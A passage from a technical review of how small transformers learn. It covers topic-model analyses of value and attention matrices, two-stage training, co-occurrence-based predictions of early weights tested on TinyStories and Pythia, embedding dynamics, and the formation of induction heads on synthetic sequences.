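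$$W_{\text{diff}} = -\frac{c_1c_2+c_3}{c_2^2+Tv}, \qquad W_{\text{same}} = W_{\text{diff}} + \frac{c_3}{v},$$

$$c_1 = \frac{p_r}{(1-p_c-p_r)\,r\,Tv}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{1}{(1-p_c-p_r)\,p_m} - 1, \qquad c_3 = \frac{1}{r}.$$

With the words sorted by topic, it looks like a row of square blocks along the diagonal. For $T=10$, $v=10$ and BERT's masking rates, $c_1 \approx 0.00145$, $c_2 \approx 7.33$ and $c_3 \approx 1.156$. Hence

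$$W_{\text{diff}} = -\frac{0.0106+1.156}{53.8+100} \approx -0.0076, \qquad W_{\text{same}} \approx -0.0076 + 0.1156 = 0.108.$$

The placeholder's column has the entry $(c_2c_3-c_1Tv)/(c_2^2+Tv) \approx 0.054$ for every word.

Take a document on topics 1 and 2. The score of a word from topic 1 is the sum of four contributions:

| Visible tokens | Share of the document | Entry in $W_V$ | Contribution |
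|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0.12 | 0.0542 | 0.0065 |
| Words of topic 1 | 0.434 | 0.1080 | 0.0469 |
| Words of topic 2 | 0.434 | −0.0076 | −0.0033 |
| Words of the other eight topics | 0.012 | −0.0076 | −0.0001 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0500 |

For a word from topic 3, which the document doesn't use, the placeholder again contributes 0.0065, the few random words from topic 3 add 0.0002, and the remaining words subtract 0.0067, for a total of zero. The network therefore gives exactly the original frequencies, 0.05 for the words of the document's two topics and 0 elsewhere. Adding up the scores within each topic gives 0.5 each for topics 1 and 2, which is the mixture one can recover according to Luo and colleagues' theorem.

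The negative entries are mostly a by-product of the penalty rather than evidence against other topics. The placeholder makes up 12 per cent of every document, so its column acts as a constant. Raising that constant a little and lowering all the other entries to compensate gives the same predictions with slightly smaller weights.

### Why the value matrix would learn first

So far attention has been uniform by decree. Li and colleagues justify this with two-stage training, in which the value matrix learns while attention is still uniform, and the query and key matrices learn afterwards. The gradients at the start of training show why this order is plausible. With one-hot inputs, write $o_i = W_V\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$ for the head's output at position $i$, and $g_i$ for the slope of the loss with respect to it. The chain rule gives

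$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_V} = \sum_i g_i \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}x_j\Big)^{\top},$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_K} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\big[g_i\cdot(W_Vx_j - o_i)\big]\,(W_Qx_i)\,x_j^{\top}.$$

Attention learns slowly at first because the near-zero $W_Q$ appears in the second gradient formula but not in the first. The gradient for $W_Q$ likewise contains $W_K$.

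The bracket in the key gradient is a second small factor, which strengthens the argument. It measures how much token $j$'s contribution differs from the average, and while $W_V$ is near zero all the contributions are alike. Attending to one token rather than another therefore does not help until the value matrix has made their effects different. After that, growth in $W_Q$ enlarges the gradient for $W_K$ and vice versa, so attention should change slowly at first and then accelerate.

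Li and colleagues checked this by training all the matrices together on synthetic documents, starting from weights near zero. For roughly the first 400 steps, the value matrix grew while the key and query matrices hardly changed. From step 400 to about 1,000, the key and query matrices grew and the size of the value matrix levelled off, for which they have no firm explanation. The value matrix also kept changing direction during this second stage, so treating it as frozen is a simplification even in the runs that show the two-stage pattern best.

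They found the pattern only with certain initial weights and learning rates, and they note that it usually doesn't appear with common default settings. One likely reason is the optimiser. They compare gradient sizes, which determine the step size in stochastic gradient descent (SGD, plain gradient descent on small batches). Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which removes much of the value matrix's head start.

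The idea appeared earlier in work on translation. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) studied models that read a sentence with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words one at a time, and use attention to choose which source words to translate next. They proposed that such a model first learns which words translate to which, from how often they occur together in paired sentences, while its attention is still uniform. In their account, it then learns to attend to a source word because it has already learned that the word translates to the correct output.

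To test the first half, Snell and colleagues trained models whose attention stayed uniform throughout. They then identified which source word would be most useful to each model if it could attend to only one, and compared the results with the attention of a normally trained model. The position that received most attention in the normal model was among the top 5 per cent of useful positions in 29 to 36 per cent of cases on the three translation datasets they highlight, and in 20 to 65 per cent on four text classification datasets. Chance would give 5 to 8 per cent. A model can therefore partly learn which words are useful while its attention stays uniform, though the match is far from complete.

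They tested the second half with a copying task in which every sequence was a reordering of the same 40 words. Each input then occurs with exactly the same set of outputs, so the model can't learn anything from which words occur together. Across 20 random seeds, the model sometimes failed to learn this apparently simple task. When each sequence instead used 40 words drawn from a set of 60, the model learned to copy every time. With eight attention heads, the model could also learn the harder version, as long as at least one head had favourable starting weights. A single head can express the solution, so the extra heads helped only by making training more likely to find it.

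Li and colleagues, who arrived at the two-stage idea independently, describe Snell and colleagues' earlier version as lacking theoretical or empirical validation. That is a little harsh, since the frozen-attention and copying experiments are evidence for it. But Snell and colleagues do not show that the weights of a normally trained model change in that order, and they list cases where their approximation fails. For instance, if a model trains under uniform attention for too long, information about a keyword spreads to other positions, and the keyword's own position is no longer the most useful one.

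### What attention learns in the second stage

For the second stage, Li and colleagues freeze $W_V$ in its block form and ask which attention weights give the lowest loss. They allow a visible word to use three weights: one for other occurrences of the same word, one for different words from its topic, and one for words from other topics. Let $\beta$ be the first weight and $\alpha$ the second, both as multiples of the third. The theorem places the optimum in the range

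$$\lambda_1(\tau-1) \;<\; \frac{v-1}{v}\,\alpha + \frac{1}{v}\,\beta \;<\; \lambda_2 T.$$

With BERT's masking rates, $\lambda_1$ is about 0.58 and $\lambda_2$ about 5,900. The middle expression is a word's average attention to the $v$ words in its topic, including itself. When documents have several topics, the lower limit is above 1, so same-topic attention must exceed attention to other topics.

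The loss counts only the positions the model is trained to predict. Four fifths of these show the placeholder, whose attention the theorem leaves out, so the result comes from the remaining fifth, or 3 per cent of all positions. Half of those show the correct word. Attending to that word's topic helps there, because the block matrix turns the attention a topic receives into higher scores for all its words. The other half show a random word, usually from a topic that the document doesn't contain. The upper limit comes from these positions, where too strong a preference for the visible word's own topic would make the model's predictions worse.

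The theorem assumes that the number of topics in a document grows without bound but remains a vanishing fraction of all topics. In that limit, the formulas in the proof with $v=10$ imply that the second stage lowers the loss by only about 1 per cent. This agrees with Li and colleagues' experiments, in which a model with attention fixed as uniform had only a slightly higher loss than one with all its parameters trained. A model gains little by learning attention on topic-model text, because an average over the document already contains nearly all the useful information.

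The formula also shows that only the weighted average of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matters. A block-shaped value matrix adds up the attention that a topic receives, regardless of how that attention is divided among the topic's words. Same-word attention can therefore be high or low without affecting the loss.

### A second solution with the opposite attention

The penalty on large weights made the block matrix the unique answer. Without it, other matrices fit equally well under uniform attention, and the simplest has 1.156 on the diagonal and 0 for every pair of different words. The placeholder's column holds −0.0014. In the two-topic document, a word from topic 1 now scores

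$$1.156 \times 0.0434 - 0.0014 \times 0.12 \approx 0.05,$$

and a word from topic 3 scores $1.156 \times 0.00015 - 0.0014 \times 0.12 \approx 0$. These are the same predictions as before. Each word simply predicts itself, in proportion to how often it is visible.

Li and colleagues treat this matrix as another way to encode topic structure, but it is hard to see where the topics are, since moving words between topics at random would not change any entry. The matrix works because every word's frequency is exact in an infinitely long document, so knowing the topic adds no information. In a two-topic document of 120 words, however, each relevant word occurs 6 times on average, give or take 2.4, while the average count over a topic's ten words is 6, give or take about 0.5. Pooling by topic, as the block matrix does, then gives a much better estimate of each word's expected count.

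The two solutions behave differently once attention starts to learn. With the diagonal matrix, the best strategy at a position that shows the correct word is to attend to other copies of that word, because the matrix then gives a high score to that word and almost none to others. Li and colleagues prove that same-word attention must grow at least in proportion to the number of topics in the document. Attention to a different word from the same topic must stay below $1/((v-1)r)$ of same-word attention, or about 13 per cent in the example. In the limit used in the proofs, Li and colleagues' formulas imply that this strategy lowers the loss by about 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the block matrix. The gain depends on masked prediction, which leaves the correct word visible at some of the positions it tests. The next token is hidden from a next-token model when it makes its prediction,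 so it can't use this strategy.

### Trained models on synthetic documents

Li and colleagues tested these predictions with ten topics of ten words each and documents of 100 to 150 words. Unlike in the proofs, the topic mixtures came from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, and most documents had two to four topics. This setup is closer to LDA than the theory is, but it isn't full LDA because the topics still had no words in common.

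They trained with SGD and Adam, and with squared and logarithmic loss, at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the whole model, the table of inner products between embeddings had the predicted blocks under all four combinations of optimizer and loss, though in some cases it was close to the diagonal version. With one-hot embeddings, the value matrix also formed blocks under all four combinations, whether or not they trained the attention weights too.

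One combination, squared loss with SGD, produced only faint blocks. Without the penalty on large weights and with uniform attention, entries inside the blocks averaged 0.0055, and a random sample of the others averaged −0.0002. This difference is many times larger than chance would produce, so the pattern is real. But the theory requires a difference of about 0.116 at any optimum, which is twenty times larger, so this run presumably stopped well short of an optimum.

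The attention results depend on which value matrix the model found. Li and colleagues sorted their runs by its shape and then averaged the attention weights. All the runs below used the logarithmic loss:

| Value matrix | Optimiser and learning rate | Same word | Different word, same topic | Word from another topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Adam, 0.003 | 0.0076 | 0.0108 | 0.0069 |
| Blocks | Adam, 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.0100 | 0.0071 |
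| Blocks | Adam, 0.03 | 0.0045 | 0.0116 | 0.0067 |
| Blocks | SGD, 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.0106 | 0.0067 |
| Blocks | SGD, 0.03 | 0.0140 | 0.0103 | 0.0064 |
| Diagonal | Adam, 0.01 | 0.0918 | 0.0018 | 0.0026 |

With a block-shaped value matrix, different words from the same topic received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as words from other topics in every setting. Same-word attention varied threefold and followed no consistent order. Li and colleagues describe it as the highest of the three in most settings, but it is clearly the highest only with SGD at a learning rate of 0.03. The theorem predicts this variation because same-word attention does not separately affect the loss.

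With a diagonal matrix, a word gave about 0.092 of its attention to each copy of itself, 0.0026 to each word from another topic, and 0.0018 to each different word from its own topic. A word that occurs six times in a document would give more than half its attention to its own copies. The theorem explains why same-word attention dominates, but not why different words from the same topic received the least attention.

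These averages come from a few selected runs. The SGD row at 0.01 is a single run, and the other block rows cover three runs each. Li and colleagues dropped SGD at 0.003 because the loss stayed much higher, and in those failed runs all three kinds of attention were about equal. The diagonal row covers the seven of ten runs in which the diagonal was clearly visible. The table is good evidence that both kinds of solution occur, but weak evidence of how often each does.

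### Reading topics off attention

The same-topic ratio of attention doesn't show whether these models have learned which words belong together, whether or not identical words are counted. Leaving out identical words, as is usual, would give a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.7 for the block models and $0.0018/0.0026 \approx 0.7$ for the diagonal ones, so the diagonal models would seem to avoid attending to words from the same topic. Including identical words, with each of a topic's ten words weighted equally, would raise the diagonal models' ratio to about 4.

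That information is in the value matrix, so measuring attention alone misses it. A head can have perfectly uniform attention, and a same-topic ratio of exactly 1, while its value matrix sorts the whole vocabulary by topic. The first stage of training would produce such a head. The location of the topic structure also depends on which parts are trained. The embeddings alone can encode it when the attention matrices are fixed, and the value matrix can encode it when the embeddings are fixed. A weak topic signal in one part of a network is therefore poor evidence that the whole network lacks topic structure.

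The same-topic ratios above 1 in BERT-type models are therefore compatible with more than one mechanism.

### Topics as rankings of tokens

*Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) studies a one-layer next-token model with a fixed output layer and an identity value matrix. It trains only the matrix that combines queries and keys, the part that the first stage freezes. The paper also defines a topic differently, as a set of rankings of the tokens that may appear in the context, one for each possible last token. The next token is always one that ranks highest among those present. Two topics can use the same words and differ only in their rankings.

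Earlier work showed that gradient descent on such a model settles on attention weights that reproduce the ranking. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez study one model trained on two topics. They prove that for a text from the first topic, attention never reverses that topic's ranking, although tokens of different rank can become equal. The model can still leave the topic, because its output sums attention over all copies of a token, so enough copies of a low-ranked token can outweigh a single copy of a high-ranked one. A change of topic is possible only if some lower-ranked token occurs more often than every higher-ranked token, and they prove that this becomes less likely as the text gets longer.

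The same copy-counting effect lets the diagonal value matrix work in Li and colleagues' model, where a word's score also grows with the number of its visible copies. But the assumption that the correct next token is always already in the context is strong. Under it, the model only has to select a token from the context, whereas a model of LDA text must often give probability to words that the document has not yet used.

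## Theory: early weights predicted from co-occurrence statistics

The topic-model proofs require documents from a known generator. For natural text, some theories instead predict a network's weights from counts of which words follow each other and which occur together. These predictions work best early in training, when the weights are still small and simple approximations hold.

### Attention to words that distinguish the next one

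In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a next-token model with one attention layer and one output layer. They call a context word distinct if it occurs before only one next word, and common if it occurs before many. For example, "pond" is distinct if it appears only in texts that continue with "swims", while "the" is common. They prove that attention starts out uniform, then moves towards distinct words and away from common ones.

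The gradient for the key matrix, given in the previous section, suggests why. It increases attention to a word when that word helps the prediction more than average. Once the output layer has linked "pond" to "swims", attending to "pond" helps in every text that contains it. Attending to "the" helps in some texts and hurts in others, so the effects largely cancel.

Distinct words also compete with each other for attention. The model predicts from the last word of the text, whose query determines where to attend. Distinct words that rarely occur with that last word lose attention first, and those that often do gain it. The process slows down before one word takes all the attention, at a point that depends on the learning rates of the two layers, and leaves a nearly fixed mixture of words.

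The proof assumes that the model has no position information, that texts are long, and that the output layer learns faster than attention. The last assumption is close to assuming two-stage training, so the proof does not explain why attention is learned later. Im and colleagues add that the analysis leaves out the causal mask. Tian and colleagues checked the pattern on synthetic data and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but not on a large pretrained model.

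In a small corpus, "calculus" might happen to occur only before "swims", and attention would then favour it as if it were informative. Tian and colleagues conclude that a large dataset makes such coincidences less likely, because the word eventually appears before other next words too.

### Three maps from a tiny corpus

Im and colleagues train all the weights together with plain gradient descent, without assuming that any layer learns faster. Their network has several layers, residual connections, a causal mask and learned relative positions. It is simplified in other ways, with no MLPs, one attention head per layer, and a single matrix $W$ in place of the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, so the residual stream has one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary. Each matrix has 9 million entries with a 3,000-word vocabulary and would have 2.5 billion with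 GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which makes this design impractical for a full-size model.

Their theorem states that if the initial weights are small enough, then for a limited number of steps each weight matrix stays close to a known multiple of a matrix that one can compute from the corpus. Three maps are enough to build all of these matrices. A corpus of four sentences illustrates them:

- pond fish swims
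- pond frog swims
- tree bird sings
- tree wren sings

The vocabulary has eight words. The model predicts the next word at two positions in each sentence, so it makes eight predictions in total.

The bigram map records which word directly follows which. For words $i$ and $j$ and a vocabulary of $V$ words,

$$\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\left(P(j \mid i) - \frac{1}{V}\right),$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of predictions made from word $i$. "Pond" accounts for a quarter of the predictions, and "fish" follows it half the time, so the entry is $0.25 \times (0.5 - 0.125) = 0.094$. "Swims" never directly follows "pond", so that entry is $0.25 \times (0 - 0.125) = -0.031$.

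The interchangeability map, $\Sigma = \bar B^{\top}\bar B$, compares two words by what comes directly before them:

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \sum_k \bar B_{ki}\bar B_{kj}.$$

"Fish" and "frog" never occur in the same sentence, but both follow "pond", and their entry in the map is 0.0107. The entry for "fish" and "bird", which follow different words, is −0.0049. The map measures whether words can fill the same place in a sentence, not whether they have similar meanings. In a corpus of children's stories, for example, the words closest to "happy" include "sad", "scared" and "angry".

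The context map covers longer distances. Its entry for a next word $i$ and an earlier word $j$ is

$$\bar\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{m=1}^{t}P(x_{t+1}=i,\ x_m=j) - \mu_j,$$

where $T$ is the number of predictions per text and $\mu_j$ makes the entries for each earlier word average zero. In effect, it measures how much of the text before $i$ consists of $j$. "Pond" makes up half of the text before "swims", and "swims" ends half of the sentences, so the sum is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.125$. Subtracting $\mu_{\text{pond}} = 0.047$ leaves 0.078. The entry for "pond" and "sings" is −0.047. The bigram map cannot tell these two cases apart, because neither verb directly follows "pond".

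### How the weights use the maps

The output matrix $W_O$, which turns the residual stream into scores for the next word, starts to grow in the direction of the bigram map. When the current word is "fish", the stream contains the one-hot vector for "fish", and $W_O$ raises the score of "swims".

Each value matrix grows towards $\bar\Phi^{\top}\bar B^{\top}$. When a position attends to "pond", this matrix adds positive amounts to the coordinates for "pond" (0.020), "fish" and "frog" (0.010 each), because their usual successors occur after "pond". It adds negative amounts to the coordinates for "tree", "bird" and "wren", whose usual successors do not. The output matrix converts these coordinates into next-word scores, so attention to "pond" raises the score of "swims" by 0.0021 and lowers that of "sings" by 0.0018, before scaling. It also raises the scores of "fish" and "frog" by as much as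 that of "swims", because the context map does not account for how far apart words are.

The attention matrix grows towards a matrix $\bar Q$, which scores each earlier word by how well it predicts the next word. In the first sentence, "swims" follows "fish". The product $\Sigma\bar\Phi$ gives "pond" a score of 0.0021 for predicting "swims" and "fish" itself a score of 0.0016. The calculation subtracts the average over the visible positions, assigns the result to the current word, and averages over the corpus. Attention from "fish" therefore shifts slightly towards "pond". The learned position weights grow from the same scores, summed by distance instead of by word.

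The value and output matrices together produce the scores that guide attention. Attention therefore moves towards words whose effect on the output already improves the prediction, as in Tian and colleagues' model. The leading terms favour frequent words as well as informative ones. In this corpus "fish" alone determines the verb, but "pond" scores higher simply because it occurs in twice as many sentences.

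### Why attention moves last

If all the weights start at zero, the network gives every word the same probability. Changing the value or attention matrices would have no effect, because the output matrix multiplies everything by zero. With learning rate $\eta$, the first step therefore changes only the output matrix, which becomes $\eta\bar B$.

The gradient for a value matrix contains the output matrix as a factor. The output matrix is $\eta\bar B$ after one step, so the second step sets each value matrix to about $\eta^2\bar\Phi^{\top}\bar B^{\top}$. The gradient for the attention matrix contains both the output matrix, which is about $2\eta\bar B$ after two steps, and the value matrix. The third step therefore makes the attention matrix about $2\eta^4\bar Q$.

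Adding up the changes over $s$ steps gives

$$W_O \approx s\eta\,\bar B,\qquad W_V \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^{\top}\bar B^{\top},\qquad W \approx \left(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,\bar Q.$$

When $s$ is large, the three multipliers are close to $s\eta$, $(s\eta)^2/2$ and $(s\eta)^4/8$. If $s\eta = 0.02$, they are about $0.02$, $0.0002$ and $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Attention starts late and stays very small while the others grow, even though all the matrices train together at the same learning rate.

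This supports the order that two-stage training assumes. In Li and colleagues' account, separate query and key matrices slow each other down. This network has no such matrices, so its attention develops later only because the matrices after it are small.

The same formulas hold for every layer, so all layers start out learning the same associations and specialise only afterwards. The theorem requires the number of layers $L$ to be at most $\sqrt{T}/4$, and it covers only steps with

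$$s\eta \le \min\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt{T}},\ \frac{1}{12L}\right).$$

For a three-layer network that makes 200 predictions per text, the limit is $s\eta \le 0.028$. With a learning rate of 0.005, this allows only five steps.

Even within those five steps, the theorem barely constrains attention. It allows an error of $13s^5\eta^5T$, which is about $2.5\times10^{-5}$ after five steps. The predicted attention matrix is about $2.2\times10^{-8}$ times the size of $\bar Q$, and the inequalities in the proof keep that size below about 40. The allowed error is therefore larger than the whole prediction, so whether attention follows $\bar Q$ has to be tested by experiment.

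### The test on short stories

Im and colleagues trained a network of this kind, with three layers and a vocabulary of 3,000 words, on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories written by GPT models. They measured the cosine similarity between each weight matrix and its predicted form, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.

With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 epochs (passes through the training texts). There are 32 steps per epoch, so $s\eta$ reached 16, and the agreement held at almost 600 times the limit in the theorem. However, the network had probably learned little by then. If a pair of words makes up 1 per cent of the text, its bigram entry is at most 0.01, and its predicted score after 100 epochs is at most 0.16, which raises the second word's probability by less than a fifth.

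The run with a learning rate of 0.05 is more informative because the loss fell from 8.00, equivalent to random guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35. The theorem does not cover even one step at this rate. All the matrices still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. Cosine similarity does not measure size, so these figures confirm the predicted directions but not the first, second and fourth powers.

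Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the network trained at the higher rate and measured the loss again, which gives some evidence about the sizes.

| Matrix with its predicted component removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Attention, layers 1 to 3 | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value, layers 1 to 3 | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| Output | 8.287 |

As the theory predicts, the output matrix matters most and attention hardly matters. Removing the predicted part of the output matrix makes the network worse than random guessing. Removing the predicted part of an attention matrix barely changes the loss, so the network is still limited, and most of its improvement so far has come from bigrams and averages over the context.

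The bigram map links "red" to "ball", "truck" and "balloon", and the context map links "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "boat". Im and colleagues picked these examples from each word's 30 strongest associations, choosing words for which the expected relations were visible, so the examples do not show how often the maps' associations make sense.

### The test on Pythia

The 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model has MLPs, many heads per layer and compressed embeddings, so its matrices do not have one row per word. To compare it with the theory, Im and colleagues fed it one token at a time and recorded the vectors before and after each layer. They averaged the query–key products over the heads and used the recorded vectors to translate the averages into tables of token pairs. They then compared the relations between tokens in these tables with those in the predicted matrices, which they computed from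 100,000 web documents.

Early in training, every layer's output vectors agree strongly with the predicted value matrix, and attention agrees strongly with $\bar Q$ in every layer except the first. This agreement weakens as training continues, starting in the earlier layers, but much of it persists for a long time. A second collection of web text gave very similar results. Leaving out the MLPs changed the results noticeably only in the first layer, which suggests that early MLPs may store associations much as the value matrices do.

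Individual heads vary more. Im and colleagues followed the heads in layers 2, 13 and 24. Those in layer 2 took longer to match the prediction, and those in layer 13 were the quickest to diverge from one another. A layer's average can therefore look regular while its heads are already specialising.

This is good evidence that simple word statistics shape a real model early in training, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. With one token as input, the model has no context to attend to, so the test measures which tokens a layer would associate but not what its heads do in a sentence. Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from the small network but not from Pythia, so it is unclear how much Pythia depends on it.

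Pythia's developers also trained it with Adam, which largely prevents matrices with larger gradients from growing faster early in training. The powers of $s\eta$ depend on plain gradient descent, so Pythia's weights could match the predicted directions without following the predicted timing.

### Embeddings that learn one direction at a time

One-hot inputs leave open how an embedding matrix develops. The simplest setting in which to study this is word2vec, a 2013 method that learns word vectors without any attention. It increases the inner product of words that occur near each other and decreases that of randomly paired words. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replace its loss with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors. With a suitable weighting of the word pairs, training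 then fits the inner products to the table

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other and $P_iP_j$ is what it would be by chance. A pair that occurs four times as often as chance has an entry of $3/2.5 = 1.2$, and a pair that occurs exactly as often as chance has 0.

One can split $M$ into independent directions (its eigenvectors), each with a strength $\lambda$. If the embeddings start small, their own strength $a$ along each direction follows, in suitable units of time,

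$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(\lambda - a).$$

The strength grows exponentially while it is small and levels off at $\lambda$. It grows faster when $\lambda$ is larger, so the strongest directions appear first. Starting from $a = 0.0001$, a direction with $\lambda = 1$ reaches half its final strength at time 4.6, and one with $\lambda = 0.5$ at time 8.5. The embeddings therefore gain one direction after another until they have used all their dimensions.

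Karkada and colleagues found that this approximation behaves much like word2vec. On Wikipedia, the strongest directions correspond to recognisable topics, even without the assumption that a topic model generated the text. However, the exact solution applies only when the other layers are absent. In a Transformer, an embedding also receives gradients through attention and MLPs, which both change during training.

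### Embeddings that learn one context word at a time

*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) includes a nonlinear layer and finds a different sequence of stages. Embeddings first reflect how each token relates to the correct answer on its own, and later how it does so in combination with other tokens. The paper calls the underlying statistics signatures. The order-zero signature of a token $a$ is the distribution of correct answers $y$ among examples that contain it, $P(y \mid a)$. The order-one signature is the joint distribution of the answer and one other token $b$ in those examples, $P(y, b \mid a)$, and each higher order adds one more token.

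Their basic model adds the embeddings of the input tokens, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each coordinate, and multiplies by the unembedding. Take two tokens with embeddings $e_a$ and $e_b$, and let $\sigma(z) = z + z^2$. If $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of the correct answer, the slope of its score with respect to $e_a$ is

$$u_y \odot (1 + 2e_a + 2e_b),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. Averaged over all examples that contain $a$, the part $u_y \odot 1$ depends only on $P(y \mid a)$. The part $u_y \odot 2e_b$ depends on which other token accompanies which answer, so it carries the order-one signature. When the entries of $e_b$ are about 0.01, this part is about fifty times smaller. The full gradient also subtracts a similar expression for the model's current predictions, which are uniform at first.

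The general result assumes that $\sigma$ is a polynomial and that the initial weights have a standard deviation of $d^{-\gamma}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the matrix and $\gamma > 1/2$. Each additional context token then contributes a factor of about $d^{-\gamma}$, so a signature of order $m$ starts out about $d^{-m\gamma}$ times as strong as one of order zero. Many language models use a standard deviation of 0.02, which for $d = 768$ corresponds to $\gamma \approx 0.59$, just inside the range the theory covers.

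Once the embeddings have grown large, all orders contribute to the gradient on the same scale, and the highest order contributes most. This result assumes that the embeddings become large and that the polynomial's degree is much higher than the number of tokens. It does not predict the final embeddings.

### Addition as a test case

Yao and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic, where they could compute the signatures exactly. In one task, the model adds two numbers from 1 to 40. The number 5 leads to each answer from 6 to 45 equally often, and 6 does the same for 7 to 46. Because 5 and 6 share 39 of their 40 answers, their order-zero signatures have a cosine similarity of 0.975, while 1 and 40 share only one answer. The embeddings should therefore first form an ordered line, and they had done so by epoch 100. By epoch 1,100, odd and even numbers had also separated, a pattern that is in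 the order-one signature but not the order-zero signature.

In modular addition, where answers wrap around after 40, every number leads to every answer equally often. The order-zero signatures are identical, and all the number embeddings at first moved in almost the same direction. The model learned nothing useful in this period. Later the embeddings formed a ring, and the model solved the task.

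Yao and colleagues also varied the modulus $M$ in a task that used numbers from 1 to 20. When $M$ was 4, 5, 10 or 20, it divided 20 exactly, so the order-zero signatures were identical, and the model needed thousands of epochs to reach 95 per cent accuracy. For other values of $M$, it usually needed a few hundred. Small initial weights can therefore delay learning when the simplest statistic contains no useful information. In the modular task, fixed random embeddings initially did better than trainable ones because they kept the numbers distinct.

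The same stages appeared in the same order in a model with attention instead of the nonlinear layer. Its embeddings developed a clear mathematical pattern, but the model never solved modular addition, so organised embeddings are not enough if the layers above cannot use them. Attention also affects how fast embeddings change. In a task where only one of eight tokens mattered, attention to the other seven fell almost to zero, and their embeddings then hardly changed.

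### The staircase in a language model

For natural text, the order-zero signature is the next-token distribution, which is a row of Im and colleagues' bigram map without the frequency weighting and centring. Yao and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter Transformer on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including code and mathematics. For the 200 most frequent tokens, they correlated embedding similarities with similarities between next-token distributions. The correlation rose quickly from near zero, peaked very early, then fell gradually to a stable level above zero.

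Their evidence that order-one statistics enter later is weaker. At each checkpoint, they fitted one set of weights over possible context tokens to turn order-one signatures into predicted embeddings, then tested the predictions on held-out tokens. The error fell quickly and stayed low. But an order-one signature nearly contains the order-zero one. If a comma appears in almost every preceding text, putting all the weight on the comma gives almost exactly the next-token distribution, so the error could be low even if the embeddings contained little information about context. The falling correlation shows that something other than the next-token distribution came to shape the embeddings, but it doesn't show that this was the order-one signature.

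Attention also follows the predicted pattern, at least early in training. In each layer, Yao and colleagues passed the embeddings through the value and output matrices and compared the results with next-token statistics weighted by how much attention each token receives. The two were clearly correlated at that stage.

Next-token statistics already have much of the structure that researchers find in trained embeddings. Yao and colleagues computed these statistics directly from the corpus, without a network. In a two-dimensional plot, number tokens lie in order along a curve and the seven weekdays form a cycle. Colours, countries, family roles and programming languages form separate groups. Counts could therefore supply such structure, but frequent tokens and familiar categories are the easiest cases. Counts for rare words are sparse, and the 200-token test does not include them.

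## Controlled experiments: how copying heads form on synthetic sequences

Corpus counts don't help a model predict a word pairing that is new in the current text. If a story introduces a girl named Tamsin Oakes, the model should predict "Oakes" after the next "Tamsin", even if the two words never occur together in its training data. Researchers can't study how a network learns this with topic-model documents, which ignore word order, so they train small Transformers on artificial sequences in which order matters and some pairings change from one sequence to the next.

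### Fixed pairs and changing pairs

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) combined both kinds of pairing. The researchers measured how often each of 65 characters follows another in a small collection of Shakespeare's text, and generated 256-character sequences from those frequencies. In each sequence, a few trigger characters are always followed by an output character chosen for that sequence alone. If "q" leads to "m" in one sequence, it may lead to "e" in the next. A model can store the ordinary pairs in its weights, but it must read the trigger pairs from the context. The output after a trigger's first appearance is unpredictable, so the researchers scored only later ones.

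A two-layer Transformer with one head per layer predicted these outputs with over 99 per cent accuracy when every sequence used the same triggers, and with 95 per cent when the triggers varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 per cent. The two-layer model had formed a previous-token head and an induction head. The induction head responded only to the triggers when they were fixed, but to every repeated character when they varied. In the second case, both the copied character and the usual successor were candidates for the next character, and the model often predicted the copied one when it would otherwise have been unlikely.

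### Which matrix learns first

To follow individual matrices, Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. Random vectors of 128 numbers are nearly perpendicular, so a matrix can store pairs of them:

$$W = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^{\top}.$$

If $W$ stores the pair "q" and "m", multiplying it by the vector for "q" gives approximately the vector for "m", and the other stored pairs contribute little. Bietti and colleagues call such a matrix an associative memory. An induction circuit needs three of them:

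- The first layer's key matrix pairs each position with the one before it.
- The second layer's key matrix pairs a trigger with the record that the first layer leaves at the next position.
- The second layer's output matrix pairs each attended character with a higher score for the same character.

The query matrices are fixed in this model, so only the key matrices learn how queries match keys. For each memory, Bietti and colleagues measured recall, the share of inputs whose best match is the correct partner. They then trained the model only on the outputs of repeated triggers and froze some matrices for the first 300 steps.

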